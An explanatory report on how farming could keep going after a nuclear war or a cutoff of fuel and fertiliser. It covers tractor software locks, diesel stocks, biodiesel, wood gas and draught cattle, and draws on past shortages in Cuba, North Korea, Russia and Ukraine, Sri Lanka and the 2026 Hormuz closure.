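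Many machines on farms today predate the locks, because Deere estimates the average life of a combine at 17 years and the FTC notes that a large tractor can work for 20 years or more. The locks had no sharp start date. A machine built before about 2011 generally has no urea system to trigger cuts in engine power, but it may still have controllers that need the maker's software, as Deere's list of planters from 2004 shows. Before about 2000, most engines were simple enough for a mechanic to repair without a computer.

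A simple model that assumes steady sales gives the approximate share of machines older than each date. If every machine lasts exactly L years, the share older than a years is 1 − a/L. If machines last L years on average and are equally likely to be scrapped at any age, the share is e^(−a/L). Real fleets should fall between the two. The 17-year lifetime is Deere's figure, and the other two are assumptions.

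| Machine | Average life | Built before 2011 | Built before 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine | 17 years | 12–41% | 0–22% |
| Large tractor | 25 years | 40–55% | 0–35% |
| Small tractor | 40 years | 63–69% | 35–52% |

Perhaps a tenth of American combines, a fifth of large tractors and nearly half of small tractors are old enough to be largely free of locks. These shares overstate what the old machines could do, because farmers give most of the work to their newest and largest machines. But neighbours could share an old combine and run it day and night. If a tenth of the combines harvested three times their usual area, they could bring in about 30% of the crop, or somewhat less if they are smaller than average.

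Software locks matter much less in poorer countries. India buys more tractors than any other country, and most of them are small, with simple engines that a village mechanic can repair.

The newer machines would not stop all at once either. If one in ten developed a fault each year that only unavailable software could clear, 73% would still be working after three years (0.9³). If one in four did, 42% would still be working. Nobody has published the true rate, which would be the most useful number for judging how much the locks matter.

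### Locks against ordinary shortages

Every tractor, old or new, also wears out parts and uses up fluids. The table gives typical service intervals and how long each item would last on a tractor that works 500 hours a year.

| Item | Typical life | Time at 500 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Engine oil and filter | 250–500 hours | 6–12 months |
| Fuel filter | 500 hours | 1 year |
| Battery | 4–6 years | 4–6 years |
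| Tyres | 3,000–5,000 hours | 6–10 years |

Farmers could make most of these last longer. Oil past its date is still much better than none, and a tractor with worn tyres can usually still pull a plough, though slowly. Diesel would probably run short before any of these, and tractors would then work fewer hours and wear out more slowly. Combines are more vulnerable, since a single broken belt or bearing can stop one in the middle of harvest.

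Diesel exhaust fluid could run out much sooner. A tractor uses roughly 4 litres of it for every 100 litres of diesel, and the fluid keeps for only about a year. It is made from urea, which comes from the same ammonia plants as nitrogen fertiliser, so a war that cut off fertiliser would cut off the fluid too. South Korea faced a shortage in late 2021, when China, which supplied nearly all of its industrial urea, restricted exports. South Korea's lorries came close to stopping, and the government rationed the fluid and sent a military aircraft to Australia to fetch more.

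A hectare of grain that takes 80 litres of diesel needs about 3 litres of diesel exhaust fluid, which contains little more than a kilogram of urea. Any country with some fertiliser left could spare that much, but it would have to purify the urea because ordinary farm grades can foul the catalyst. Engines could instead run without the fluid if their software allowed it. The override in the Stipulated Order is for use "in connection with or following equipment repair", so it does not cover running out of fluid. A government would need the manufacturers to issue a different program, preferably before the war.

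Locks also make the shortage of parts worse. Mechanics who can't get new parts take them from dead machines, and a country with fuel for only a third of its tractors would have plenty of idle ones to strip. Tyres, pumps and injectors from the same model will often fit. But controllers are among the most delicate parts of a modern tractor, and a salvaged one may be useless without the software to pair it.

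Which of these limits would stop tractors first depends on the country. In a non-combatant country that has lost its imports but still has electricity and dealers, shortages of fluid, filters and belts would probably stop more machines than software locks in the first year or two. In a combatant country, the servers, phone networks and dealers could fail together, and a new tractor could be out of action from its first serious fault, though most of those tractors would already be short of diesel.

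## How long would fuel last, and could animals and people replace it?

Grain farming needs little diesel for the amount of food it produces. A hectare of American maize takes about 50 litres for a season's field work and hauling, and can yield 10 tonnes of grain. A country that had lost its oil supply could therefore keep tractors running long after most other vehicles had stopped, if it saved its remaining fuel for farms and got it to them.

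### Diesel per hectare

Michigan State University Extension's *Taming farm fuel costs using farm level planning* adds up the diesel used for each job on typical maize and soybean farms. The table converts these figures to litres per hectare. The range for the mouldboard plough, which turns the soil over, comes from Iowa State University and CropWatch's *Fuel Requirements*, a University of Nebraska guide.

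| Operation | Diesel, litres per hectare |
|---|---|
| Mouldboard ploughing | 16–21 |
| Chisel ploughing, which loosens the soil without turning it | 8 |
| One pass with a field cultivator | 6 |
| Planting maize | 5 |
| One pass with a sprayer | Less than 1 |
| Combine harvesting | 12 for maize, 9 for soybeans |
| Hauling grain half a mile | 2 |
| Hauling it ten miles further | 14 |

The season's total is 52 litres for maize with a chisel plough and 38 litres for soybeans without one. A farm's actual use can be 35% higher or lower, according to Hanna (2005), in *Fuel Required for Field Operations*, and tractors from before 1990 often burn at least 10% more. Clay soil takes more fuel to till than loam, and sand takes much less.

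Sowing into unploughed soil, a method called no-till, takes 13 litres of fuel per hectare before harvest, compared with 49 when using a mouldboard plough, according to CropWatch. But no-till farmers rely on herbicides to kill the weeds that a plough would bury. Once herbicides ran out, many would have to plough again and cultivate between the rows, with each cultivation pass using about 4 litres per hectare. Ploughing, two diskings, combining and a ten-mile haul together take nearly 80 litres per hectare. Demand for diesel could therefore rise as stocks fell, although a smaller crop would take less hauling.

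Farming uses a small share of most countries' fuel. Australian agriculture burned 2,225 million litres of diesel in 2019, according to CommBank's *How Aussie farmers are navigating fuel and fertiliser pressures* (2026). That was roughly 7% of the country's diesel, but it supplied more than 80% of farms' energy.

### A year's supply, if farms get all of it

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how long farm machinery could run if refining stopped worldwide. They put the diesel already in storage at 147,000 ktoe (thousand tonnes of oil equivalent) and farms' yearly demand for oil products at 111,062 ktoe:

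147,000 ÷ 111,062 = 1.32 years

That is nearly 16 months, which they treat as about a year. The actual time could be slightly longer because some of the demand is for products other than diesel.

The calculation assumes that farms get every litre. The world normally burns roughly 28 million barrels of diesel and similar fuels a day, or about 1.4 million ktoe a year, so with ordinary use the same stock would last less than six weeks. The world burns as much diesel in a month as farms need in a year, so if governments took a month to begin rationing, they would lose the fuel for about a year of farming.

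Moersdorf and colleagues leave 172,000 ktoe of petrol for essential transport, but most heavy lorries run on diesel. In *Wood Gasification*, Nelson, Turchin and Denkenberger (2024) counted the fuel for moving food as well as growing it, and found that stocks would last 195 days on average at current rates of use, with an 80% range of 158 to 481 days. The average is oddly close to the bottom of that range, so it is best treated as rough. Even so, half a year is a more realistic starting point than sixteen months, because fuel is also needed to move grain to people who live far from the farm.

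Fuel shortages in Australia's farming districts in 2026 gave some evidence of how farms fare when fuel is scarce. The districts ran short within weeks after the United States and Israel attacked Iran and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. CommBank's *'Never seen this': fuel shortages hit farming towns* (2026) reported that all three filling stations in one farming town had run out, while the energy minister said the country had enough fuel and blamed stockpiling. One distributor received 10% of its usual daily allocation, according to Our News' *Fuel situation changing daily* (2026).

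Just before sowing, six in ten of 638 grain growers in South Australia had had diesel deliveries delayed, cut or cancelled (Tiller, *Fuel Panic Buying Raising Alarm for SA Grain Growers Ahead of Seeding*). One had already stopped some machines to save fuel for spraying. In Victoria, a member of parliament told the agriculture minister about a farmer with enough diesel to sow a quarter of his crop (Parliament of Victoria (2026)). The National Farmers' Federation said that independent retailers supply most rural fuel, so farms get nothing when wholesalers cut those retailers off. It asked the government to prepare to give food priority under a 1984 emergency fuel law.

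ABARES, the Australian government's farm forecaster, wrote in June that higher costs had been more of a problem than physical shortages (ABARES's *Australian Crop Report June 2026* (2026)). By September it expected a winter crop of 61 million tonnes, the fourth largest on record, and found no significant effect from fuel or fertiliser (ABARES's *Australian Crop Report September 2026* (2026)). Good rain helped, as did the government's decision to let companies release up to 762 million litres of petrol and diesel from their emergency reserves, which would have covered four months of farm use if it had all been diesel.

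This is an encouraging sign that farmers can cope with a short interruption, but tankers were still arriving in Australia, and after a nuclear war they might not. The episode also suggests that farms at the end of a supply chain can run out of fuel while national stocks are still ample. Diesel supplies were also slow to recover. Oman Observer's *Oil's Iran war recovery masks a diesel shortage* (2026) reported that diesel was still scarce in November, nine months into the shock, even though crude oil was plentiful again.

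Transporting diesel uses very little fuel. A lorry carrying 30,000 litres burns about 150 litres on a 400-kilometre round trip, or 0.5% of its load. It would be harder to find drivers, keep roads open, run depot pumps without mains power and prevent theft. Much of the stock is also at refineries and ports, which an enemy may well have bombed.

Storage is a smaller worry for the first year. Diesel keeps for a year or more in a clean, cool, full tank. In a damp or half-empty tank, water collects at the bottom and microbes grow there, making a sludge that blocks filters. In a nuclear winter, cold could cause problems sooner, because wax crystals form in summer-grade diesel near 0°C. Farmers can thin it with kerosene if they have any.

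### The 1979 study of an attack on refineries

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, was much more optimistic about farm fuel. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) considered a Soviet attack that used ten missiles or bombers to do as much economic damage as possible. OTA chose oil refineries as targets because there are few of them, they take a long time to build and an economy can't do without their products. It thought the attacked refineries would probably never run again and that restoring an adequate fuel supply would take years.

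Even so, OTA expected farms to get adequate supplies, because agriculture used only 4 or 5% of the nation's petroleum and people need food. The government would ration petrol immediately. Farmers would pay much more for fuel but could pass the cost on to customers. Livestock production might shrink sharply, since raising and slaughtering animals and refrigerating the meat takes far more energy than growing crops.

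The arithmetic behind this is sound, since a surviving third of refining capacity could supply farming's share about seven times over. OTA was less hopeful about the Soviet Union after an American attack on its refineries, and expected agricultural shortfalls to cause particular problems there. Farming's small share of national fuel use doesn't guarantee a harvest if the farm economy is already struggling.

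OTA also assumed a limited attack, after which the government, railways and most power stations would still work. An undamaged refinery still needs electricity, crude oil, catalysts and spare parts, and Blouin and colleagues argue that supply chain failures would spread well beyond the places attacked. For a combatant country after a full-scale war, or any country in a long blackout, the stock estimates are a better guide than OTA's reasoning, which fits an undamaged country with its own oil and refineries. A country that imports all its refined fuel, such as New Zealand, would have only the fuel already in its tanks.

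### Pumps and dryers

The irrigated fifth of the world's cultivated land produces about 40% of the food. A power cut may change little where water flows to the field by gravity, but crops that rely on water pumped from a well lose it within days. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that all powered irrigation, including diesel pumps, stops at once and never resumes, even though tractors keep their fuel through the first year.

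That looks inconsistent, but a sensible government might make the same choice. Suppose that a dry-country crop needs 500 millimetres of irrigation in a season, and that the water table is 50 metres down. That is 5,000 tonnes of water per hectare, and lifting it takes:

5,000,000 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 50 m ≈ 2.5 billion joules, or 680 kilowatt-hours

A pump that is 70% efficient needs about 970 kilowatt-hours, and a diesel engine burns about 280 litres to supply it. That is more than five times the fuel for all the work on a hectare of maize. Where rain-fed land is available, the same diesel would grow more food there. Lifting water 5 metres from a river takes a tenth as much diesel, 28 litres, which could be well worth using. A person working a treadle pump at 75 watts for eight hours a day would need about 160 days to do that lifting for one hectare, so human power suits a vegetable plot better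 than a wheat field. Solar pumps would keep working wherever their electronics survived.

Grain dryers are the other large user of energy. Maize often comes off the field at about 22% moisture and must be dried to about 15% to keep it from going mouldy in a bin. Drying a 10-tonne crop means evaporating about 900 kilograms of water. A heated dryer typically uses 5 megajoules per kilogram of water, so the job takes around 180 litres of propane, plus electricity for the fans. That is more than twice the energy in the diesel for the field work.

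Farmers can avoid most of this fuel use if they accept some losses. Maize left standing will dry in the autumn wind, though some stalks fall over and birds eat some of the grain. Before heated dryers, American farmers stored whole ears in narrow slatted cribs, where moving air dried them over the winter. Combines shell the grain as they harvest it, so filling a crib takes an old-fashioned ear picker or many people picking by hand. Wheat needs no dryer in a dry summer. A nuclear winter would make drying harder because crops would ripen late, if at all, and go into storage wet.

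### Growing tractor fuel

Oilseeds are the most direct replacement for diesel. A hectare of canola that yields 3 tonnes of seed gives about 1,100 litres of oil from a mechanical press. Reacting the oil with methanol and a little lye splits off the glycerol and leaves biodiesel, a thinner fuel that most diesel engines can burn. Biodiesel holds about 9% less energy per litre than ordinary diesel.

Matt Boyd of Adapt Research has led close study of this option in New Zealand. The country's stored diesel would last only weeks with ordinary use and months with strict rationing. Boyd's team found that, in a normal climate, feeding the whole population on wheat alone could take as little as 5.4 million litres of diesel a year, compared with 12.3 million for potatoes and 38.7 million for dairy.

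Growing the wheat would take about a litre of diesel per person per year. New Zealanders burn roughly 10 million litres a day, so half a day's ordinary use would grow a year's basic food. That excludes fuel for ambulances, most lorries and other competing uses, but even a small reserve kept strictly for farms could achieve a lot. At 1,100 litres of fuel a hectare, some 5,400 hectares of canola would replace the diesel for the wheat.

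Boyd's team concluded that home-grown biodiesel could run New Zealand's farm machinery if the country invested well before the crisis (University of Otago, *Greater fuel resilience needed*). New Zealand has instead closed its only oil refinery and a plant that made biodiesel from tallow, and dropped a plan to require biofuel blends (Bioenergy Association, *Biofuels key to food security and shipping resilience for NZ*, 2025).

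Counting only liquid fuel, a hectare of canola takes about 50 litres of diesel to grow and replaces about 1,000. Including the gas used to make the nitrogen fertiliser and methanol might raise the input to the equivalent of 300 litres, still well below what the crop replaces. The ecologist Mike Joy objected on RNZ (2024) that growing and processing the crop takes as much energy as the fuel returns, but these figures don't support that. He would rather see farms that need no fossil fuel at all.

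But Joy's point about dependence is fair. Without nitrogen fertiliser, a canola crop might yield 450 litres of oil instead of 1,100. *Biodiesel production in New Zealand* reports low and variable oil yields in trials on marginal soils, so fuel crops would probably need good arable land. Methanol is a bigger obstacle, because factories make nearly all of it from natural gas or coal. Without methanol, a farmer could warm or thin filtered vegetable oil and burn it in an old engine, but doing so in a new engine could ruin the injectors.

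Replacing all the world's farm fuel at a yield of 1,100 litres a hectare would take about 130 million hectares, or 7–8% of cultivated land. At the low-input yield, it would take nearly a fifth. The fuel would compete with food, since the oil from one well-fertilised hectare could supply a year's calories for about a dozen people.

### Wood gas

An engine can also run on wood. Inside a gasifier, wood burns with too little air, and the hot charcoal turns carbon dioxide and steam into carbon monoxide and hydrogen:

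C + CO₂ → 2CO
C + H₂O → CO + H₂

A filter removes tar and ash, and the engine burns the cooled gas. The US Forest Service notes that drivers in Europe, Asia and Australia used wood gas when petroleum ran short in the Second World War. Decades later FEMA, the US emergency agency, sponsored illustrated instructions for building a gasifier in a petroleum emergency. The builders mounted one on the front of a farm tractor, which ran in the field on wood chips alone.

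That test is limited evidence for modern tractors, because the design is meant for four-cylinder petrol engines and most tractors now have diesels. A diesel engine has no spark plugs, so it still needs a little diesel to ignite the gas. Engines also lose power on wood gas, and a modern tractor's controllers might register the altered fuel supply as a fault.

About 3 kilograms of dry wood replace a litre of diesel, so a hectare's field work would take around 120 kilograms of wood, plus 10 litres of diesel for ignition. That quantity of wood is not a major obstacle, but it has to be cut into even chips. In *Wood Chipper Design for Biofuel Production*, Vennard, Pearce and Denkenberger (2024) tested a simple chipper intended for use after a loss of industry.

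Nelson and colleagues estimated that wood gas, fuller use of vehicles and lower food consumption could together stretch fuel stocks from an average of 195 days to 757, with an 80% range of 382 to 1,501. Eating less helped most, but diesel ran out first in every case. The result depends heavily on how soon people start installing gasifiers and how many they can build, and nobody has tried building them at that scale without electricity. Wood gas is probably most useful in older petrol lorries and pickups, where it would free diesel for the fields.

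### The surplus of cattle

Before tractors, animals did the heavy farm work. Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues calculated in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* that the world has 1.23 hectares of cultivated land per head of cattle, based on 1,725 million hectares and 1,400 million cattle. A typical preindustrial figure was 7.4 hectares per animal. By that measure, the world has six times as many cattle as it would need, without counting horses, mules, camels and buffalo.

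Moersdorf and colleagues used 5 hectares per animal, partly because modern cattle are not bred for work. At that rate, farming would need 345 million cattle, still only a quarter of the herd. But the herd includes calves, and the usable surplus is even smaller.

Many of the cattle are far from the cropland where they would be needed. Brazil has more than three for every hectare of cropland, while Ukraine, a major grain exporter, has about one for every 15 hectares. Cole and colleagues think some animals could be moved. A herd can walk perhaps 15 kilometres a day if it finds grass and water on the way, so cattle could be walked within a region but not from Brazil to Ukraine.

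Few cattle in rich countries have ever pulled a load. A patient handler can teach a grown cow to draw a light cart in weeks or months, but an ox takes about four years to reach full strength. The handlers need training too, and in much of Europe and North America the people who could teach them work at museums and on small farms.

Working in pairs, 345 million cattle would also need about 170 million yokes and a similar number of ploughs. Farmers in South Asia and Africa already own many, but those in Iowa have almost none, and tractor ploughs are much too heavy for oxen to pull. Cole and colleagues suggest making ploughs from wood or from iron dug out of landfills. They expect animal-drawn harvesting machines to take several years to arrive.

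Feeding oxen should be manageable in a normal climate. A working ox eats about 4 tonnes of dry matter a year, and 5 hectares of poor wheat would leave at least 10 tonnes of straw. Straw alone does not provide enough nutrition for heavy work, so the ox would also need hay or about 200 kilograms of grain over the ploughing season. That much grain is about 2% of the wheat from the 5 hectares. In a severe nuclear winter, there might be neither straw nor grass.

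Slaughter is the greatest threat to the surplus. Under famine plans, people usually eat most of the livestock early, and a country that ate its herd in the first winter could not breed a new one in time. Someone would need to pick out the young, strong and docile cattle before the slaughter began, and start training them while tractors still had fuel.

### A 500-hectare grain farm

A large farm in Ukraine or the American Midwest might have 500 hectares of grain and a few workers. The table compares ways to farm this land for a year, with 50 litres of diesel per hectare as the baseline. The labour figures are rough estimates for a wheat crop of about 2 tonnes per hectare.

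| Method | Needed each year for 500 hectares |
|---|---|
| Diesel, with tillage | 25,000 litres |
| Diesel, no-till, grain stored on the farm | 13,000 litres, and herbicide |
| Biodiesel, canola with fertiliser | 25 hectares of canola |
| Biodiesel, canola without fertiliser | 60 hectares of canola |
| Wood gas in adapted diesel tractors | 60 tonnes of dry wood and 5,000 litres of diesel |
| Cattle and hand harvest | 68–100 cattle, and 100–250 people at harvest |
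| Hand tools only | About 400 people to dig the land in 60 days, and 100–250 at harvest |

A pair of oxen pulling a plough that cuts a furrow 25 centimetres wide must walk 40 kilometres to plough one hectare. At about 0.3 hectares a day each, 50 pairs would finish the farm in 33 days, which is slow but workable if the weather holds.

The harvest determines how many workers a farm needs. American farmers in 1830, using a walking plough, sickle and flail, spent around 135 hours on each hectare of wheat. At that rate, 500 hectares would take about 35 people working for a year. But ripe wheat sheds its grain if it stands too long, and a person with a sickle cuts between a tenth and a quarter of a hectare a day. Cutting 500 hectares within 20 days would take 100 to 250 people, and more if they were inexperienced.

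The crop would feed well over 4,000 people, so there would be enough workers if those people lived nearby, but on the prairies they don't. Cole and colleagues warn that North America and Oceania might have too few people to farm their land without machines, and that most of those who would have to do the work have never farmed by hand. High fuel prices alone can make people return to hand work. *Why diesel is the most vulnerable fuel when faced by geopolitical shocks* (Cabral, 2026) shows Cuban farmers ploughing by hand because diesel had become too expensive.

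Most farms could combine methods. Cattle suit ploughing because it can be spread over weeks. Cutting and threshing have to be done quickly and take the most labour, and each litre of diesel in a combine saves one or two days of hard work. A farm with some trained cattle and a working combine would do best to plough with the cattle and keep its diesel for the harvest. Harvesting the whole 500 hectares takes about 6,000 litres. Six hectares of canola would supply that much fuel each year, or about 15 hectares without fertiliser, as long as the farmer sowed the canola while there was still diesel for the first harvest.

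## What happened when countries lost their farm inputs?

Several countries have lost most of their fertiliser or fuel within a few years, though none has lost every farm input at once. Some of the best-known cases followed the collapse of the Soviet bloc around 1990. Cuba and North Korea lost the Soviet oil and trade they had relied on, and farmers in Russia and Ukraine could no longer afford the fertiliser their own factories made. Sri Lanka banned imports of fertiliser and pesticides in 2021. In 2026 the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a third of seaborne fertiliser.

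### Cuba after 1990

In the 1980s Cuba farmed with tractors and heavy doses of fertiliser, and grew sugar cane in huge fields. It sold the sugar to the Soviet bloc at favourable prices and bought oil, fertiliser and food in return. According to *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*, imports supplied about half the calories and protein Cubans needed.

Russia's oil deliveries to Cuba fell from 13.3 million tons in 1989 to 1.8 million in 1992. Imports of fertiliser and pesticides fell by 80%, according to Weltagrarbericht, a German website on world agriculture. Power cuts lasted up to 20 hours a day.

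Estimates of how much less food Cubans had range from 18% to 40%. Surveys in Havana and Cienfuegos, cited in *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans*, found that average intake fell 36%, from 2,899 kilocalories a day in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993. *Childhood Atopic Diseases* gives the 40% figure, which is for the food energy available per person. Garfield and Santana's 1997 research, which appears in *Economic Sanctions Affecting Household Food and Nutrition Security*, used national health data and put the fall at 18% for calories and 25% for protein. People in the two cities may have gone hungrier than Cubans overall, since rural families could grow some of their own food.

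An average of 1,863 kilocalories is slightly below the 1,911 that Xia and colleagues count as enough to keep a person alive and working. In most countries, an average that low would mean many people starved, because some would get far less than others. Cuba had no mass famine, probably mainly because its ration system shared out the basic foods fairly evenly. The diet still made anaemia more common, and a lack of vitamins contributed to an epidemic of optic neuropathy that damaged the sight of about 50,000 people.

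Cubans lost imported food and farm inputs at the same time, so the fall in their diet overstates the damage to the harvest. A rough calculation separates the two. Garfield and Santana found that food imports fell by about half. If those imports had supplied half the diet, their loss took away 25% of it. Of a total fall of 36%, the other 11 points came from Cuba's own farms, which had supplied 50, so home-grown food fell by about 22%. A total fall of 40% would make that 30%. (The 18% estimate does not fit, because the lost imports alone would exceed it.)

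Farm output as a whole seems to have fallen much further. SourceWatch's *Special Period in Time of Peace*, a wiki page, quotes a drop of 54% between 1989 and 1994, with especially large falls in sugar and tobacco. Cubans got little of their food from either crop, but sugar had paid for the imports.

With little diesel, Cuban farmers went back to oxen, and the number of working oxen roughly doubled during the 1990s to about 400,000. Cuba had two advantages that Iowa or Ukraine would lack. It still had plenty of older farmers who knew how to train and drive oxen, and it could grow crops all year, so ploughing late did not mean losing a whole season.

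In the cities, people planted vegetables in raised beds of compost on vacant lots. Food First's *Cultivating Havana* (1999) describes a national campaign to double food production with half the previous inputs. The gardens supplied much of Havana's fresh produce and vitamins that people had lacked, but they could not have replaced the missing calories. Vegetables contain about 250 kilocalories per kilogram, so each person would have needed about 4 kilograms a day to fill a daily gap of 1,036 kilocalories.

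Accounts differ on how far the change to organic methods rescued Cuban farming. Monthly Review's *The Paradox of Cuban Agriculture* (2012) calls the country a world-class case of ecological agriculture and reports that food production per head grew by 4.2% a year from 1996 to 2005, the fastest growth in Latin America and the Caribbean. Sceptics answer that Cuba still imports most of its food, and the World Food Programme has put the share at 70–80%. The two sides are partly counting different things, since imported wheat, rice and chicken provide a lot of calories and protein, while the home-grown successes were mostly vegetables, roots and fruit.

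The growth also started from a very low base. Nine years at 4.2% raise output by 45%, which, from SourceWatch's figure for 1994, would bring production back to only about two-thirds of its 1989 level. Several things besides farming methods also changed. The government broke up most state farms in 1993 and let farmers sell surplus food at market prices from 1994. Venezuela supplied cheap oil from 2000, and the United States began exporting food to Cuba soon afterwards. Cuba is good evidence that an organised country can get through several years on a fraction of its former inputs, but much weaker evidence that low-input farming alone could feed it.

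### North Korea's famine

North Korea lost the same trading partner and had a famine. The country is mountainous and has short summers, and its government had tried to make it self-sufficient by using as much fertiliser per hectare as almost anywhere in the world. Electric pumps watered much of the rice.

Most of the fertiliser came from North Korea's own factories, but those factories needed coal and electricity. The power stations also needed coal, the mines needed power and spare parts, and the trains that hauled the coal ran mostly on electricity. When the Soviet Union stopped selling on easy terms, each shortage made the others worse. By 1993 imports from Russia had fallen to about a tenth of their level in the late 1980s. China made up part of the difference, then cut its grain exports in 1994 when its own supplies tightened. The fertiliser plants nearly stopped, even though no one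 had bombed them. This is the best real example of the spreading industrial failure that Blouin and colleagues expect after a nuclear war.

By most estimates, fertiliser use fell by 70–80%, and about four-fifths of the farm machinery stood idle for lack of fuel and parts. The state sent soldiers, students and office workers to transplant rice by hand. They needed more food for this heavy work just as rations were shrinking.

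Nobody knows exactly how far North Korea's harvest fell, because the government published inflated figures. South Korean estimates show grain output falling by a fifth, from about 4.4 million tonnes in 1991 to 3.5 million in both 1995 and 1997. UN agencies, which counted fewer crops, put the harvests of 1996 and 1997 below 3 million tonnes, when the country needed roughly 5 million.

North Korea's harvest had begun to shrink before floods in the summers of 1995 and 1996 destroyed crops, ruined grain stores and filled coal mines with water. A drought followed in 1997. The economists Heather Smith and Yiping Huang concluded that the loss of farm inputs was the main cause of the agricultural crisis and that the weather was at most a secondary one. The government blamed the famine on the weather, which also made it easier to ask for foreign help. The floods probably did more damage than they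 would have earlier, because hungry people had stripped hillsides for firewood and extra maize plots, leaving less vegetation to hold the soil.

Estimates of the death toll range from 220,000, given by a North Korean official, to 3.5 million, which a South Korean charity extrapolated from interviews with refugees. Most of the refugees came from the north-east, the worst-hit region, so that figure is almost certainly too high. Demographers have used census data instead. Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West first estimated 600,000 to 1 million deaths, then lowered this to about half a million after the 2008 census. Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek estimated 240,000 to 420,000. The later estimates amount to 1–2% of the population, though they depend on the government's own censuses.

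The way food was distributed made the shortage deadlier. The industrial cities of the north-east grew little food, and the state cut off their rations first. It also restricted travel and private trade, which people usually rely on to find food when an official system fails. Farmers hid some of their grain because they expected the state to take it.

From 1995, South Korea, Japan, China, the United States and the World Food Programme sent food, which at its peak fed roughly a third of the population. South Korea began sending fertiliser in 1999, and harvests were above 4 million tonnes again within a few years. Without this help, the death toll would surely have been much higher.

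### Russia and Ukraine in the 1990s

In Russia and Ukraine, fertiliser use fell even further than in Cuba. After 1991 their governments withdrew farm subsidies and freed prices, and the cost of inputs rose much faster than the price of grain. Russian farms cut fertiliser use by about 85% between 1990 and 1995. Ukrainian farms applied 141 kilograms of nutrients per hectare in 1990 and 13 in 2000.

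Grain yields in Ukraine fell from 3.5 tonnes per hectare to 1.9 over the same ten years, a loss of about 45%. In Russia, average yields in the late 1990s were only about a fifth below those of the late 1980s. Lack of rain limits the crop on much of Russia's grain land, so fertiliser had never added as much there. Soviet farms had also wasted a lot of fertiliser, so the first cuts probably reduced harvests little. Farmers also stopped sowing some of the poorest land, which raised the average yield. The total harvest is a better measure of the damage, and it fell from an average of about 104 million tonnes a year in 1986–90 to 65 million in 1996–2000.

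Yet according to *Food security and nutrition in the Russian Federation*, Russians' calorie intake stayed constant, even though the share of people in poverty rose from 12% to 46% between 1992 and 1998. Meat and milk became too expensive for many families, farms slaughtered about half of the country's cattle, and Russia stopped importing large amounts of feed grain. People went on eating bread and potatoes, many from their own garden plots. Famine planners assume that a country can save itself by moving grain from animals to people, and this happened in Russia without a plan.

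Yields fell for several reasons. Farms did not replace tractors that broke down, pesticide use collapsed, and the state and collective farms were falling apart. But those who could pay could still get diesel, and the fertiliser factories kept working and exported most of their output. Russia also imported a good deal of meat and received some food aid. The two countries therefore mainly show how yields change over a decade with very little fertiliser, in a normal climate and with at least some machinery.

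### Sri Lanka's ban on fertiliser imports

The effect of losing farm inputs is much easier to separate from other causes in Sri Lanka, at least for the first few months. In spring 2021 President Gotabaya Rajapaksa banned imports of synthetic fertiliser and pesticides, partly to save foreign currency and partly to make the country's farming organic. His government withdrew most of the ban in November.

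The first rice harvest after the ban was normal because farmers still had fertiliser imported earlier. The main crop, sown that autumn, produced 1.9 million tonnes of unmilled rice, according to official statistics, down 37% from 3.1 million a year earlier on about the same area of land. Press reports often said that rice output fell by 20% in the first six months, which placed the loss too early and made it too small. Yields in American maize trials fell by a similar amount, about a third, in the first harvest without fertiliser.

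Tea production fell less and more slowly, from about 299 million kilograms in 2021 to 251 million in 2022, a drop of 16%. Tea bushes live for decades and can draw on reserves in their roots and in the soil. World Bank economists later compared crops by their dependence on fertiliser and found that production and exports of the most dependent crops fell steeply. They estimated that the average Sri Lankan lost the equivalent of a few per cent of income, and that farmers and estate workers lost more.

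Sri Lanka's government had expected organic fertiliser to replace synthetic fertiliser, but there was far too little of it. Compost contains perhaps 1–2% nitrogen, so replacing 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare takes 5 to 10 tonnes of compost. The government turned away a shipment of organic fertiliser from a Chinese company after Sri Lankan scientists reported harmful bacteria in it.

After the main harvest, the causes become harder to separate. Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency and defaulted on its debts in April 2022. Fertiliser was legal again, but few farmers could afford it, and diesel was scarce. Over all of 2022, the rice harvest was about a third smaller than in 2021. By mid-2022, UN agencies counted 6.3 million people, more than a quarter of the population, as short of food. Soaring prices contributed at least as much to this as the smaller supply of rice. The country imported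 rice to cover the shortfall, and India and the World Bank lent money for urea. In 2023 the harvest recovered most of the loss.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The largest disruption to the fertiliser trade in recent times began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Fertilizer Daily (2026) reported that the number of ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz fell from 103 a day to single digits within weeks. A ceasefire in June partly reopened the route, but fighting resumed in July.

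Estimates of how much of the world's traded urea normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz range from 29% (S&P Global) to 43% (Fertilizer Daily). The estimates may differ partly because of how they count Iran's exports. Official trade figures record hardly any, but the fertiliser industry's association believes Iran is the Gulf's largest exporter of urea, according to IFPRI, a food-policy research institute in Washington. The Gulf also supplies 44–50% of traded sulphur, which phosphate factories need to make acid, and more than a fifth of traded ammonia.

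Arita, Wang and Glauber, in *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*, estimate that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked the export of about 21 million tonnes of urea a year and 4 million tonnes of diammonium phosphate (DAP). That much urea contains 9.7 million tonnes of nitrogen. Losing it for a whole year, with no replacement, would remove about 8% of the synthetic nitrogen that the world's farmers apply.

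The effect on food would depend heavily on which farmers went without nitrogen. If crops respond as wheat does at Broadbalk, 9.7 million tonnes of nitrogen adds about 130 million tonnes of grain (about 4% of the world's cereal harvest) on fields that already get plenty, but more than 400 million tonnes (about 14%) on fields that would otherwise get none.

Urea exports from the seven countries that depend on the Strait of Hormuz fell by 83% between April 2025 and April 2026, and their ammonia exports fell by 75%, according to UN News' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026). Other suppliers sold more, which fully replaced the lost ammonia but not the lost urea. Between the start of the war and mid-June, worldwide shipments of all fertilisers were 11% lower than a year earlier, according to BIMCO's *US-Iran deal could boost fertilizer shipments after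 11% drop* (2026). S&P Global's *Fresh Gulf sulfur loadings expected to lag despite Hormuz reopening* (2026) reports that dry bulk fertiliser shipments fell by 19% in May, the month after prices peaked.

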